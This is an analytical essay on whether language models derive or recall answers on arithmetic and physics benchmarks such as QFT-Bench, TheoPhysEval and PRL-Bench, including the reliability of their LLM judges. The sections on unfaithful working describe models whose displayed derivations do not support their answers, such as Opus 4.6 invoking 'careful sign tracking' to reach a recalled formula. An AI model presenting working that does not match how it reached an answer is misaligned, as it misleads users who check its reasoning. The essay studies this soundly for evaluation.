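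A clause about a discount on orders of 50 or more passed the check because the customer was buying fewer. A clause giving last month's sale price did not pass, since a reader could reasonably use either price. Many of the original "failures" may have been sensible attempts to use information that seemed relevant.

The repeat also has weaknesses. With 117 questions, it could miss a drop of a few points. A second auditing model kept 36 per cent of the clauses, compared with 12 per cent for the first, and the two agreed poorly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection. But language models did all the auditing, and a clause that confuses one model may be the kind that another labels ambiguous. Human judges would avoid that circularity.

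Sentences with no connection to the question still caused some errors. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, took sentences containing numbers from other GSM8K questions and inserted them at random. For example, a problem about the profit on a renovated house might mention that the owner runs 60 metres in each sprint. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4 to 95.7 per cent with one added sentence, and to 93.9 when there were twice as many added sentences as original ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, fell from 94.1 to 84.5 and then to 67.3.

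Sun and colleagues also deleted the final sentence, which states what to find, and the models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40 per cent of the time. They suggest that the models rely on memorised templates. Some models may have remembered the whole question, but a reader given the price of a house, the cost of repairs and the rise in its value could also guess that the question is about profit.

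## How accuracy changes with the length of a calculation

Even a solver that derives every line has more chances to make a mistake in a longer calculation. Falling accuracy is therefore evidence of recall only if it differs from the decline that such mistakes alone would produce.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, makes its errors independently and never repairs them. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which half of all attempts succeed:

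n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a whole calculation is correct falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for any success rate s, with ln(s) in place of ln(0.5). They point out that a gain in accuracy too small to notice on short tests can multiply the length of the tasks a model completes.

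Correcting errors along the way has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a solver makes an error at a given step with probability e, and catches and corrects it before moving on with probability d, the per-step accuracy p rises from 1 − e to 1 − e(1 − d).

| Error rate per step | Half of attempts succeed at | With nine in ten errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 steps | 138 steps |
| 1% | 69 steps | 693 steps |
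| 0.1% | 693 steps | 6,931 steps |

A solver may also recover from an error later on. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analysed this case. If a solver that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability c at each step, the chance sₙ of being right after n steps is

sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

which settles at c/(c + e). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is far smaller than e, because a wrong intermediate result seldom leads to the right answer by luck, and they conclude that long calculations almost always fail. A solver that rereads its work could have a much larger c. With e = 0.01 and c = 0.09, its success rate would never fall below 90 per cent.

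The assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step also fails in real calculations. Later steps often involve larger expressions, and one misunderstanding can cause errors in many lines. Step accuracy also varies between problems. If it is 0.999 for half the problems in a test and 0.9 for the other half, the average score is 48 per cent at 50 steps and 30 per cent at 500. A single p fitted to the 50-step score would predict less than 0.1 per cent at 500 steps.

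A real test shows the same slow decline. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models written procedures in which each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides earlier results. Average accuracy was 63 per cent at 5 steps and 20 per cent at 95, whereas a constant p fitted to the first figure would give 0.02 per cent at 95. The average mixes weak and strong models, whole numbers and decimals, so no single error rate describes it. Accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back. After giving a wrong final answer, the models almost never gave a correct one, but this does not show how many errors they repaired while working.

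### Early tests on longer problems

Some early models lost accuracy on longer calculations in ways that slips cannot explain. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. A solver can do this at any length by reading from left to right and switching its answer at each 1. After training on strings of 10 to 21 digits, the models did almost perfectly at those lengths but failed on longer strings. A version with 64 billion parameters did little better than one with 244 million.

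In another test, every string had 30 digits. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100 per cent within that range and no better than guessing outside it. It did no better than guessing even on strings with fewer than ten ones, which need fewer switches and should have produced fewer errors. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model counted all the ones at once, which did not help with counts it had not seen in training.

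Training on written steps did not solve the problem, although under the theorems of Nadgir and colleagues, short examples can teach every step of a long solution. On strings longer than those in training, the model made mistakes even in the early steps. Putting a few short worked examples in the prompt helped the largest model much more, and it could then write out 20-step solutions. After fine-tuning in this format, its error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step, as the pⁿ formula requires.

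Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59 per cent of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was then nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Correct answers tended to need partial calculations that were common in the training data, which they take as evidence that the model matched stored pieces. This correlation is weak evidence of recall, though, because common partial calculations may also be easier.

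When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from the fine-tuning data, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed working that contained an error. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model remembered these answers from its original training. But there are 810,000 such multiplications, so it may instead have calculated the answers without relying on its written steps.

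Newer models can multiply longer numbers. AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) reports that GPT-4o struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, while o1 struggled with numbers beyond nine digits. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without written working, but frontier models still can't do five-digit ones unless they write out the steps.

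In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal online test whose hardest problem is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but the earlier test used a rounded value as the correct answer, so it would have marked an exact answer wrong.

### Sums of products and chains of operations

The algebra benchmark by Patil and colleagues, which increases one source of difficulty at a time, includes two tests of length. One asks for a sum of 2 to 200 single-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. The other applies up to 12 operations in a row to a running result. Patil and colleagues say they used 50 problems at each level, checked the answers with SymPy and told the models to work step by step.

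Patil and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 235B. All seven are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Every model solved all the sums of up to 12 products and none of those with 30 or more. No model solved any chain of 12 operations. Because models of very different sizes failed on the sums at the same point, the researchers conclude that the transformer's architecture limits how many intermediate results a model can hold at once.

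But a model can do this task without holding many results, because it can write down one running total however many products there are. For example, it can write 42, add 15 to get 57, and then add 32 to get 89. Any limit on what a network can hold in a single forward pass therefore matters much less.

Occasional slips cannot explain the collapse in accuracy either. Solving all 50 sums of 12 products means computing 600 products without an error, so the error rate per product was probably below 0.5 per cent. Even at 0.5 per cent, a model would still solve about 86 per cent of sums with 30 products. Patil and colleagues also accepted answers within 0.5 per cent of the correct value, so for a typical sum of about 900, an answer that was off by 4 still counted as correct.

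The results for chains are just as odd. GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of four operations and none of five, yet it made no errors when adding 12 products with a running total, which is a chain of 11 additions. Such sudden drops could occur if an output limit cut off long replies, or if the model switched to answering without writing out the steps. Patil and colleagues do not state an output limit.

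The number of problems is also uncertain. Some reported scores are 17 and 67 per cent, which are impossible with 50 problems because each correct answer would add 2 percentage points. They would fit one and four correct answers out of six. Sudden drops would be less surprising in samples that small, though luck is unlikely to have produced the same drop in seven models.

### How far newer models can go

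Sinha and colleagues set a similar task and got very different results. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then a series of words whose numbers the models had to add. They searched for the longest series that each model could add in one reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The last column below gives the error rate that would produce this result under the pⁿ formula.

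| Model | Longest series | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

These reasoning models, all from 2025, kept a running sum well past 30 terms. Large models that had to answer without any working, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could not add more than six terms. Addition is easier than most derivations, however, because the order of the terms does not matter and a model can add them in separate groups.

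Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors can make later ones more likely. They edited conversations so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. At the 100th turn, large models that did not write extended working were almost perfect if their earlier answers were correct, but got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Accuracy therefore falls faster than pⁿ predicts. Qwen3 models that wrote extended working were unaffected, perhaps because they did not refer back to their earlier answers. A derivation has to build on earlier lines, so extended working may not prevent this effect there.

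A stricter test uses a calculation in which the order of the steps matters. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b carry out MD5, a procedure that scrambles a message into a 128-bit code. Simple tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy four large numbers exactly from one round to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62 per cent) were correct. The formula gives 14 per cent for p = 0.99.

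Another 71 runs on those servers never produced a code. Some were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped, and in others the model looped or finished early. The success rate across all runs there was 20 per cent. On a second provider's servers, the same model produced only two codes in 73 runs, both wrong. Many failures did not look like random slips. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. The success rate also fell sharply when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. When they kept the reasoning word for word but moved it into the model's visible replies, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls.

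Systematic checking can make much longer calculations possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

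1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each call is correct with probability p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves, and the whole solution succeeds about 34 per cent of the time. A lead of four raises the success rate to 99 per cent. The calculation assumes that calls make independent errors, and the method needs someone to break the task into steps first.

Other recent tests show failures at much shorter lengths. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight frontier models on whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules. Their accuracy fell towards chance when the proof had more than about ten levels. As proofs got longer, the models increasingly answered that the statement was unprovable, often claiming that facts were missing when they were present. The pⁿ formula does not describe this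 bias towards one answer. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a higher limit might have helped. *Even GPT-5.2 Can’t Count to Five* (2026) gives a still shorter example, in which GPT-5.2 could not tell whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how accuracy changes with length. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each puzzle progressively larger. Accuracy eventually fell to almost zero on all four, at around eight to ten disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less working. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning skills that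 generalise.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that long lists of moves run into output limits. But by Lawsen's corrected estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, so it cannot explain failures at eight. Lawsen suggests that the models ended their output before reaching the limit. In a small trial, several models wrote a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. This shows that they could produce the algorithm, but they could have recalled it, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

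Lawsen's other main objection, that the tests counted unsolvable puzzles as failures, is sound. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left together, and there is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still failed at around eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

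Sinha and colleagues interpret the Tower of Hanoi failures as errors in carrying out a known plan. Models also failed when they were given the algorithm, which fits that interpretation. These failures do not show that the models lacked a method, or that their method came from memory.

### Telling recall from accumulated slips

Accuracy that falls with length could reflect either recall or slips, but the position of the first error can help separate them. If slips are independent and equally likely at every step, a given step should be as reliable in a long problem as in a short one. This was not true of the LaMDA models, which made errors in early steps only when the whole string was too long. The Tower of Hanoi allows the same comparison, because the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the same as the full ten-disk solution. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7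 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. A few unlucky runs could produce that difference, so many attempts are needed at each size.

Comparing familiar and unfamiliar problems can also help distinguish derivation from memorisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing. But the puzzles differ in more than familiarity, because the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for each move and River Crossing requires a search.

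Success on long, freshly generated problems is stronger evidence than failure. About 5 × 10²¹ sums of 12 products can be written using only the digits 2 to 9, so the models that Patil and colleagues tested cannot have stored all the answers. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b could not have recalled the MD5 codes of new random messages. In both cases, though, the models repeated a short procedure that was either familiar or supplied to them. Newer models have completed very long research calculations in which they also had to choose the steps.

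## Physics derivations checked line by line

A physics calculation depends on choices that algebra does not settle, such as which effects to neglect and how to define each quantity. Problems often leave some of these choices unstated. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a problem that asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a lattice of interacting quantum spins, when every coupling constant equals 1. Some physicists write the interactions with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two of them, so the energies differ by a factor of four. The original problem did not specify a convention, so a model could get every line right and still miss the expected answer.

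Physics also has many famous results, which textbooks and lecture notes repeat, usually in the same few conventions, and these can mislead people as well as models. One undergraduate problem is whether a mass on a spring, slowed by drag, can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner with less than critical damping, the minimum that prevents oscillation. The answer in the key was no, matching the usual statement that critical damping is fastest. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, answered yes, and the physicist who reviewed the case for Ansari and colleagues agreed. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, but a lightly damped mass can reach the equilibrium position first and then swing past it.

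### QFT-Bench and its judge

Quantum field theory, which describes particles as excitations of fields, is a demanding test because its derivations are long and one lost sign or factor of two changes the result. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) introduces QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems ranging from hard graduate exercises to early research. Liu, Li and colleagues wrote some of the problems from scratch and adapted others from course material, adding assumptions and conventions that the originals left out. They also ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the drafts and clarified the problems that its answers showed to be ambiguous. Each problem has a formula as its answer and includes a worked solution.

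Of the 39 models tested, twelve scored above 95 per cent, and GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75 problems. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 57.3 per cent. Each problem counts for 1.3 percentage points, so the top twelve models differ by at most three problems.

These scores depend heavily on an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. SymPy first checks whether the model's formula equals the reference. If SymPy cannot confirm that they are equal, Claude Opus 5 compares the response with the reference answer and worked solution to decide whether it is correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this second stage.

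| Model | SymPy alone | With the judge | Problems added by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.0 | 100.0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3 | 98.7 | 10 |
| Kimi-K3 | 64.0 | 94.7 | 23 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 57.3 | 10 |

GPT-6.1-Sol and Kimi-K2.5 have the same score with SymPy alone, so the 13 points between them come entirely from the judge. The judge may still be right, because a correct formula may use a different but permissible convention, or a form that SymPy cannot match to the reference. Ansari and colleagues found that other automatic graders rejected even simple equivalents of the reference answer. For the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the grader gave it no credit because the reference was written as √6P/18, which is equal. On three sets of problems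 from public sources, physicists reviewed 152 rejected answers and blamed the model for only four. The rest were due to the grader, the problem or the reference answer.

Liu and colleagues had three experts in quantum field theory grade 60 responses, and the judge, Opus 5, agreed with them on correctness 98 per cent of the time. That is about one disagreement, and with so small a sample the true disagreement rate could be as high as 9 per cent. Errors at that rate could change the order of the top twelve models, but they could not account for most of the 32 points that the judge added to GPT-6.1-Sol's score.

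A model may recall a correct formula instead of deriving it. Liu and colleagues adapted the problems so that the answers would be hard to look up, but their published examples include a standard textbook result, the rate at which electrons and positrons scatter off each other. In the part of Opus 5's solution that they print, the model states the squared amplitude without deriving it, although this is the longest part of the calculation. It also notes that the formula matches the known one for two electrons scattering, with two variables exchanged. This kind of recall is less likely in *TheoPhysEval*, because its calculations are unpublished.

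### Four kinds of error

Opus 5 also sorted the wrong answers into four categories. The examples below illustrate three of them.

- Conceptual errors apply the wrong physics. One problem concerns Feynman diagrams, drawings of lines and vertices that each stand for one term in a calculation. In the theory concerned, every vertex has one attachment point for a line of the vector field. An internal line uses two of these points and an external line uses one, so 2I + E = V for I internal lines, E external lines and V vertices. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote I + E = V. In four dimensions, its final formula therefore grew by 3 with each extra vertex instead of by 1.
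- Calculation errors use the right method but lose a sign or a factor. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the square of a Higgs particle's mass as 4λ²v² instead of 2λ²v². It read off the mass as if the field's kinetic term had the standard factor of ½, which was missing in that problem.
- Instruction-following errors do not deliver the answer in the form requested. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly solved mφ + λφ² = 0 and found φ = 0 and φ = −m/λ, but failed to put the answer in a box.

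The categories overlap, since miscounting the ends of a line could also count as a calculation error. In the fourth category, strong-prior errors, a familiar formula or convention replaces the right one.

The table gives the share of failures that Liu and colleagues report in each category, for the higher-scoring half of the models and for the rest. Combining these shares with the models' accuracies, and counting 20 models in the top half, gives the approximate number of errors per 100 problems.

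| Kind of error | Top half, share of failures | Top half, per 100 problems | Others, share of failures | Others, per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 1.2 | 47.2% | 15.4 |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 1.1 | 18.6% | 6.1 |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 1.2 | 13.4% | 4.4 |
| Instruction following | 31.5% | 1.6 | 20.8% | 6.8 |

The stronger models made strong-prior errors less than a third as often as the weaker models did. These errors still make up a larger share of the stronger models' failures because conceptual errors fell even more, by a factor of about 13. The larger share therefore doesn't by itself show that stronger models lean more on memory.

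### Familiar formulas in place of derived ones

Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, made the clearest strong-prior error. The problem specifies a change in the fields of a theory and asks for the corresponding Noether charge, the conserved quantity that goes with a symmetry. The answer should be in terms of two given integrals, Q over the electric field and g over the magnetic field. The constant e sets the strength of the interaction, and θ is another constant of the theory. The specified change contains a factor of 1/e, and the charge is proportional to the size of the change, so the charge contains that factor too. Kimi-K3 correctly derived

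Q/e + θeg/(8π²).

It then multiplied this by e, so that the first term would be the conventional electric charge, and gave its final answer as

Q + θe²g/(8π²).

The two formulas describe the same conserved quantity in different units. Physicists often prefer the second, but the problem fixed the units by specifying the change in the fields. With e = 0.3, the final answer is less than a third of the correct value.

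Kimi-K3's working shows that it derived the right formula, then answered with the one it remembered from the usual textbook convention. A reader who saw only the final answer might conclude that it could not derive the right one. Liu and colleagues describe similar cases in which models derived a quantity in the specified convention and then reversed its sign to match the familiar form.

Ansari and colleagues found related errors in GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to problems it usually failed. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model has to work out where the fragments land. In all four attempts, it used the rule that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not give the centre of mass at any single moment. As with the ball thrown from a platform, the model used a correct rule where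 its conditions do not hold. In three of the four attempts at another problem, it took an extra minus sign from a paper's calculation of a related but different quantity.

Counting strong-prior errors probably underestimates how often models rely on familiar results, because when a problem uses the usual convention, a recalled formula gives the right answer and is not counted as an error.

### Correct answers with unsupported working

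To look for recall behind correct answers, Liu and colleagues checked whether the working supported each answer. Opus 5 labelled a response unfaithful if, for example, two errors cancelled, a sign changed without a reason, or a value from the literature replaced the calculated one. Skipped steps were acceptable as long as nothing contradicted them.

On average across the 39 models, 7.2 per cent of correct answers were unfaithful. The rate was roughly 20 to 40 per cent for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. Stronger models may recall fewer answers, but a simpler explanation is that weaker models make more mistakes in their working, so more of their correct answers will follow a mistake, regardless of how they found those answers.

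In one unfaithful response, Llama 4 Maverick had to calculate the determinant of a two-by-two matrix whose entries depend on two numbers, h and c. It worked out one entry as 28h² + 8h but, without explanation, wrote it in the matrix as 4h(2h + 1), which equals 8h² + 4h. The second expression is correct and leads to the right determinant. At h = c = ½, for example, the correct determinant is zero, but the first expression would have given 15.75.

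### The central charge in Opus 4.6's answer

Claude Opus 4.6 provides a subtler case. The problem concerns a pair of fields, b and c, and a parameter λ. The task is to derive the theory's central charge, a number that is also written c and that helps to classify theories of this kind. The standard method multiplies two copies of the energy-momentum tensor, one at point z and one at point w. The most singular term in the product is (c/2)/(z − w)⁴, so its numerator gives the central charge. Opus 4.6 displayed this numerator as

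−[−λ² − (λ − 1)² + 2λ(λ − 1)].

Removing the outer brackets gives λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1), which is the square of λ − (λ − 1), or 1. That implies c = 2 for every value of λ. Opus 4.6 then referred to "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2. This equals the reference answer,

c = 1 − 3(2λ − 1)².

At λ = 2 the correct value is −26, but the displayed line gives 2. The value −26 is well known because it is why the simplest string theory needs 26 dimensions.

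Doing the calculation in full shows how far the displayed line is from the answer. The energy-momentum tensor has two terms, so multiplying two copies gives four products. The two squares contribute −λ² and −(λ − 1)², and each of the two mixed products contributes −2λ(λ − 1). The numerator is therefore

−λ² − (λ − 1)² − 4λ(λ − 1) = −6λ² + 6λ − 1,

and doubling it gives the reference answer. Opus 4.6 had 2 where the mixed term should have 4, as well as sign errors. Correcting the signs alone could not have repaired its line. With a coefficient of 2, the λ² terms add up to at most 4 in size, while the answer needs 6.

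Opus 4.6 probably recalled the formula and used it to overrule a failed calculation. The mention of "many references" and the fame of the result both support this, and the only reason the response gives for the change, the signs, cannot produce the answer. The model may instead have calculated the mixed terms correctly elsewhere, perhaps in extended working before it wrote the response, and left the correction out. Opus 5 judged only the derivation shown in the response, so its label would be the same in both cases. Either way, a reader could not use the displayed derivation to verify the result.

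### How far to trust the 7.2 per cent

Opus 5 judged working much less reliably than answers. On the 60 responses that experts also assessed, it agreed with them about faithfulness 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-5.6. If experts had found about 7 per cent of responses unfaithful, a judge that called every response faithful would have agreed with them about 93 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues do not say whether Opus 5 called too many responses unfaithful or too few, so the true rate of unfaithful responses could be well above or below 7.2 per cent. Opus 5 also judged its own responses and those of other Claude models, and it may miss some of the same errors that they do.

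Their method also leaves out the most obvious cases of recall. They excluded responses with too little working to assess, including those that only stated a formula, so a model that recalled an answer and wrote nothing else would not raise the rate. A model that recalled a textbook derivation along with its answer would not raise it either.

A model can also give a wrong answer after sound working, as Kimi-K3 did. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) graded both the steps and the answers of 18 models on olympiad-level physics problems. Every model scored higher for its steps than for its answers, with Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scoring 49.6 per cent and 28.1 per cent. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because a derivation with one wrong step keeps most of its step credit but may get none for the answer. The students used as the human baseline showed a similar gap, with 65.2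 per cent for steps and 48.5 per cent for answers.

### Removing premises from a derivation

All these tests gave the model the assumptions it needed, at least in principle. Meadows and colleagues, who had earlier tested T5 and GPT-4 on generated derivations, removed some of these assumptions in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions* (2024). They used physics derivations with at least three premises, about half of their collection, and removed up to two premises from the prompt, leaving the rest of the wording unchanged. The model then had to supply what was missing or find another route to the goal. For the thrown ball, this would be like asking for the range without giving the equation for the height.

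They argue that a model that understands the reasoning should make no errors when premises are missing. This treats recall as part of doing physics, which is reasonable because a physicist who has forgotten the law of gravity cannot derive an orbit. But a model could fail this test because it did not know a fact, even if its algebra was sound. A missing premise can also allow more than one correct answer, as in the honeycomb problem. The test is most informative when only one physically sensible premise could fill the gap.

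### Errors on research papers

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated derivation errors from calculation errors in *PRL-BENCH*. They turned 100 recent theoretical and computational papers from *Physical Review Letters* into multi-part tasks. Six models attempted each task five times, with a code interpreter but no web search. GPT-5 graded the final answers and some intermediate results. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.27 out of 100.

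GPT-5 also assigned one main cause to each failed part. For most models, 45 to 55 per cent of errors came from choosing the wrong formula or physical model, 20 to 30 per cent from calculation, and only 8 to 13 per cent from derivation, which covered invalid steps and invented assumptions. Derivation errors were more common in high-energy physics, where they made up 17 per cent of errors for GPT-5.4 and 23 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. By contrast, about 64 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were incomplete or unsupported answers, often after repeated attempts to correct itself.

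Zhang and colleagues attribute the wrong formulas to gaps in the models' knowledge of physics. They add that in condensed matter physics, models often used a theoretical template that fitted only part of the problem. One would expect this error from a solver that recalls a solution plan without checking whether the problem meets its conditions.

The small share of derivation errors may understate how often the models made invalid steps, because each failed part received only one label. If a model began with the wrong formula, any invalid steps that followed could go uncounted. Strict grading may also have caused some failures. In a published sample task, the reference value for one derivative of an energy is 29.2609913710, and the instructions to GPT-5 set no tolerance for small numerical differences.

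*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a later benchmark, points to a different weakness. Forty-two physicists based its 56 tasks on their own research, and agents have to plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. No set-up passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. Reviewers who read the agents' working found that the main problems in frontier agents were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, and that gaps in knowledge and errors in execution mattered less. The tasks and models differ from those in PRL-Bench, so comparing the two results does not show a change over time.

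### Latest scores on TPBench and CritPt

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) introduced 57 new problems, from undergraduate to research level. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports the most recent scores, with Claude Opus 4.5 averaging 63.2 per cent. It solved every problem at the easiest of five levels but only 9.1 per cent at the hardest. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then.

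CritPt consists of about 70 research-style challenges written by physicists, all unpublished at the time, according to Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the top scorer on the original version, with 35.7 per cent. Current models can do much better than that score suggests. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3 per cent on the original set, but 87.5 per cent on 54 challenges that Ansari and colleagues had checked and, where necessary, repaired.

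Unclear wording explains only a little of that gap. Ansari and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-Sol on 56 challenges before repairing any of them, and it scored 82.6 per cent. They attribute most of the gap to how the answers were evaluated. In their test, the model could also use tools, while Artificial Analysis ran the challenges without agent software. The official answers are secret, so the reviewers derived their own and could use AI tools if they checked the results. If a reviewer and a model made the same mistake, the model's answer would count as correct.

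## Unpublished and open research problems

A model cannot look up the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, or that experts have solved but not published. The methods needed are usually in print, so the model can still recall much of what it needs.

### Fifty problems adapted from recent research

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues asked specialists for problems whose solutions were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Some came from unpublished research notes, but more often the contributor took a problem from a recent paper and changed it enough that the published answer no longer helped.

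One problem asks for the Page time of a certain black hole, the time at which the entropy of its radiation stops growing. An earlier paper had done a similar calculation in a spacetime with five dimensions, and the new problem has four. Chandra and colleagues expected a solver to proceed as follows:

1. Find the earlier paper and understand its set-up.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions.
3. Solve the new equations numerically, taking care at the end points, where they become singular.
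4. Work out the Page time from the solutions.

This took one of the paper's authors about a day. The new problem is in effect the published calculation with a rewritten kernel.

Chandra and colleagues graded numbers instead of formulas to avoid errors by an LLM judge. For example, one contributor asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The final version of the problem specifies the refractive index, the axion's speed and other quantities, and asks for the rate at two axion masses. Some prompts also include values that the calculation does not need. Grading numbers is more reliable, but it leaves the working unchecked.

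### Accuracy with and without web search

Five agents attempted all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without. They could write and run programs both times. The table shows how many problems each agent solved.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
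| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The average was 35.4 with web search and 34.8 without. Each agent had only one run under each condition, so chance could explain differences of a few problems. GLM 5.3 did better without the web largely because, in its run with web search, it made a sign error early in a group of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, which the prompts usually did not supply. A capable model might derive a missing formula from basic principles, but one problem uses notation from a particular paper, and Chandra and colleagues say no human could attempt it without looking up that paper. They conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, which is the most natural explanation for the small changes in accuracy.

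The answers were not in that literature, so the models could not have recalled them. Within the same solution, the models recalled formulas and used them to calculate the answers.

### Borrowed formulas and wrong answer keys

Weaker models sometimes recalled or found the right source but failed to adapt it. On the Page time problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the earlier paper's formulas unchanged, although those formulas hold only in five dimensions. Both models had web access, so they may have copied the formulas from the paper rather than remembered them. Without web access, both models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. Lengths would be correct in three dimensions, a common textbook case, so here too the models may have reused a familiar method.

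Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar error only when it could search the web. It used the initial data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the prompt. Access to the literature can thus cause the same kind of mistake as a strong prior, except that the wrong input comes from a document rather than from training.

Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers differed from the answer key. When the contributors rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

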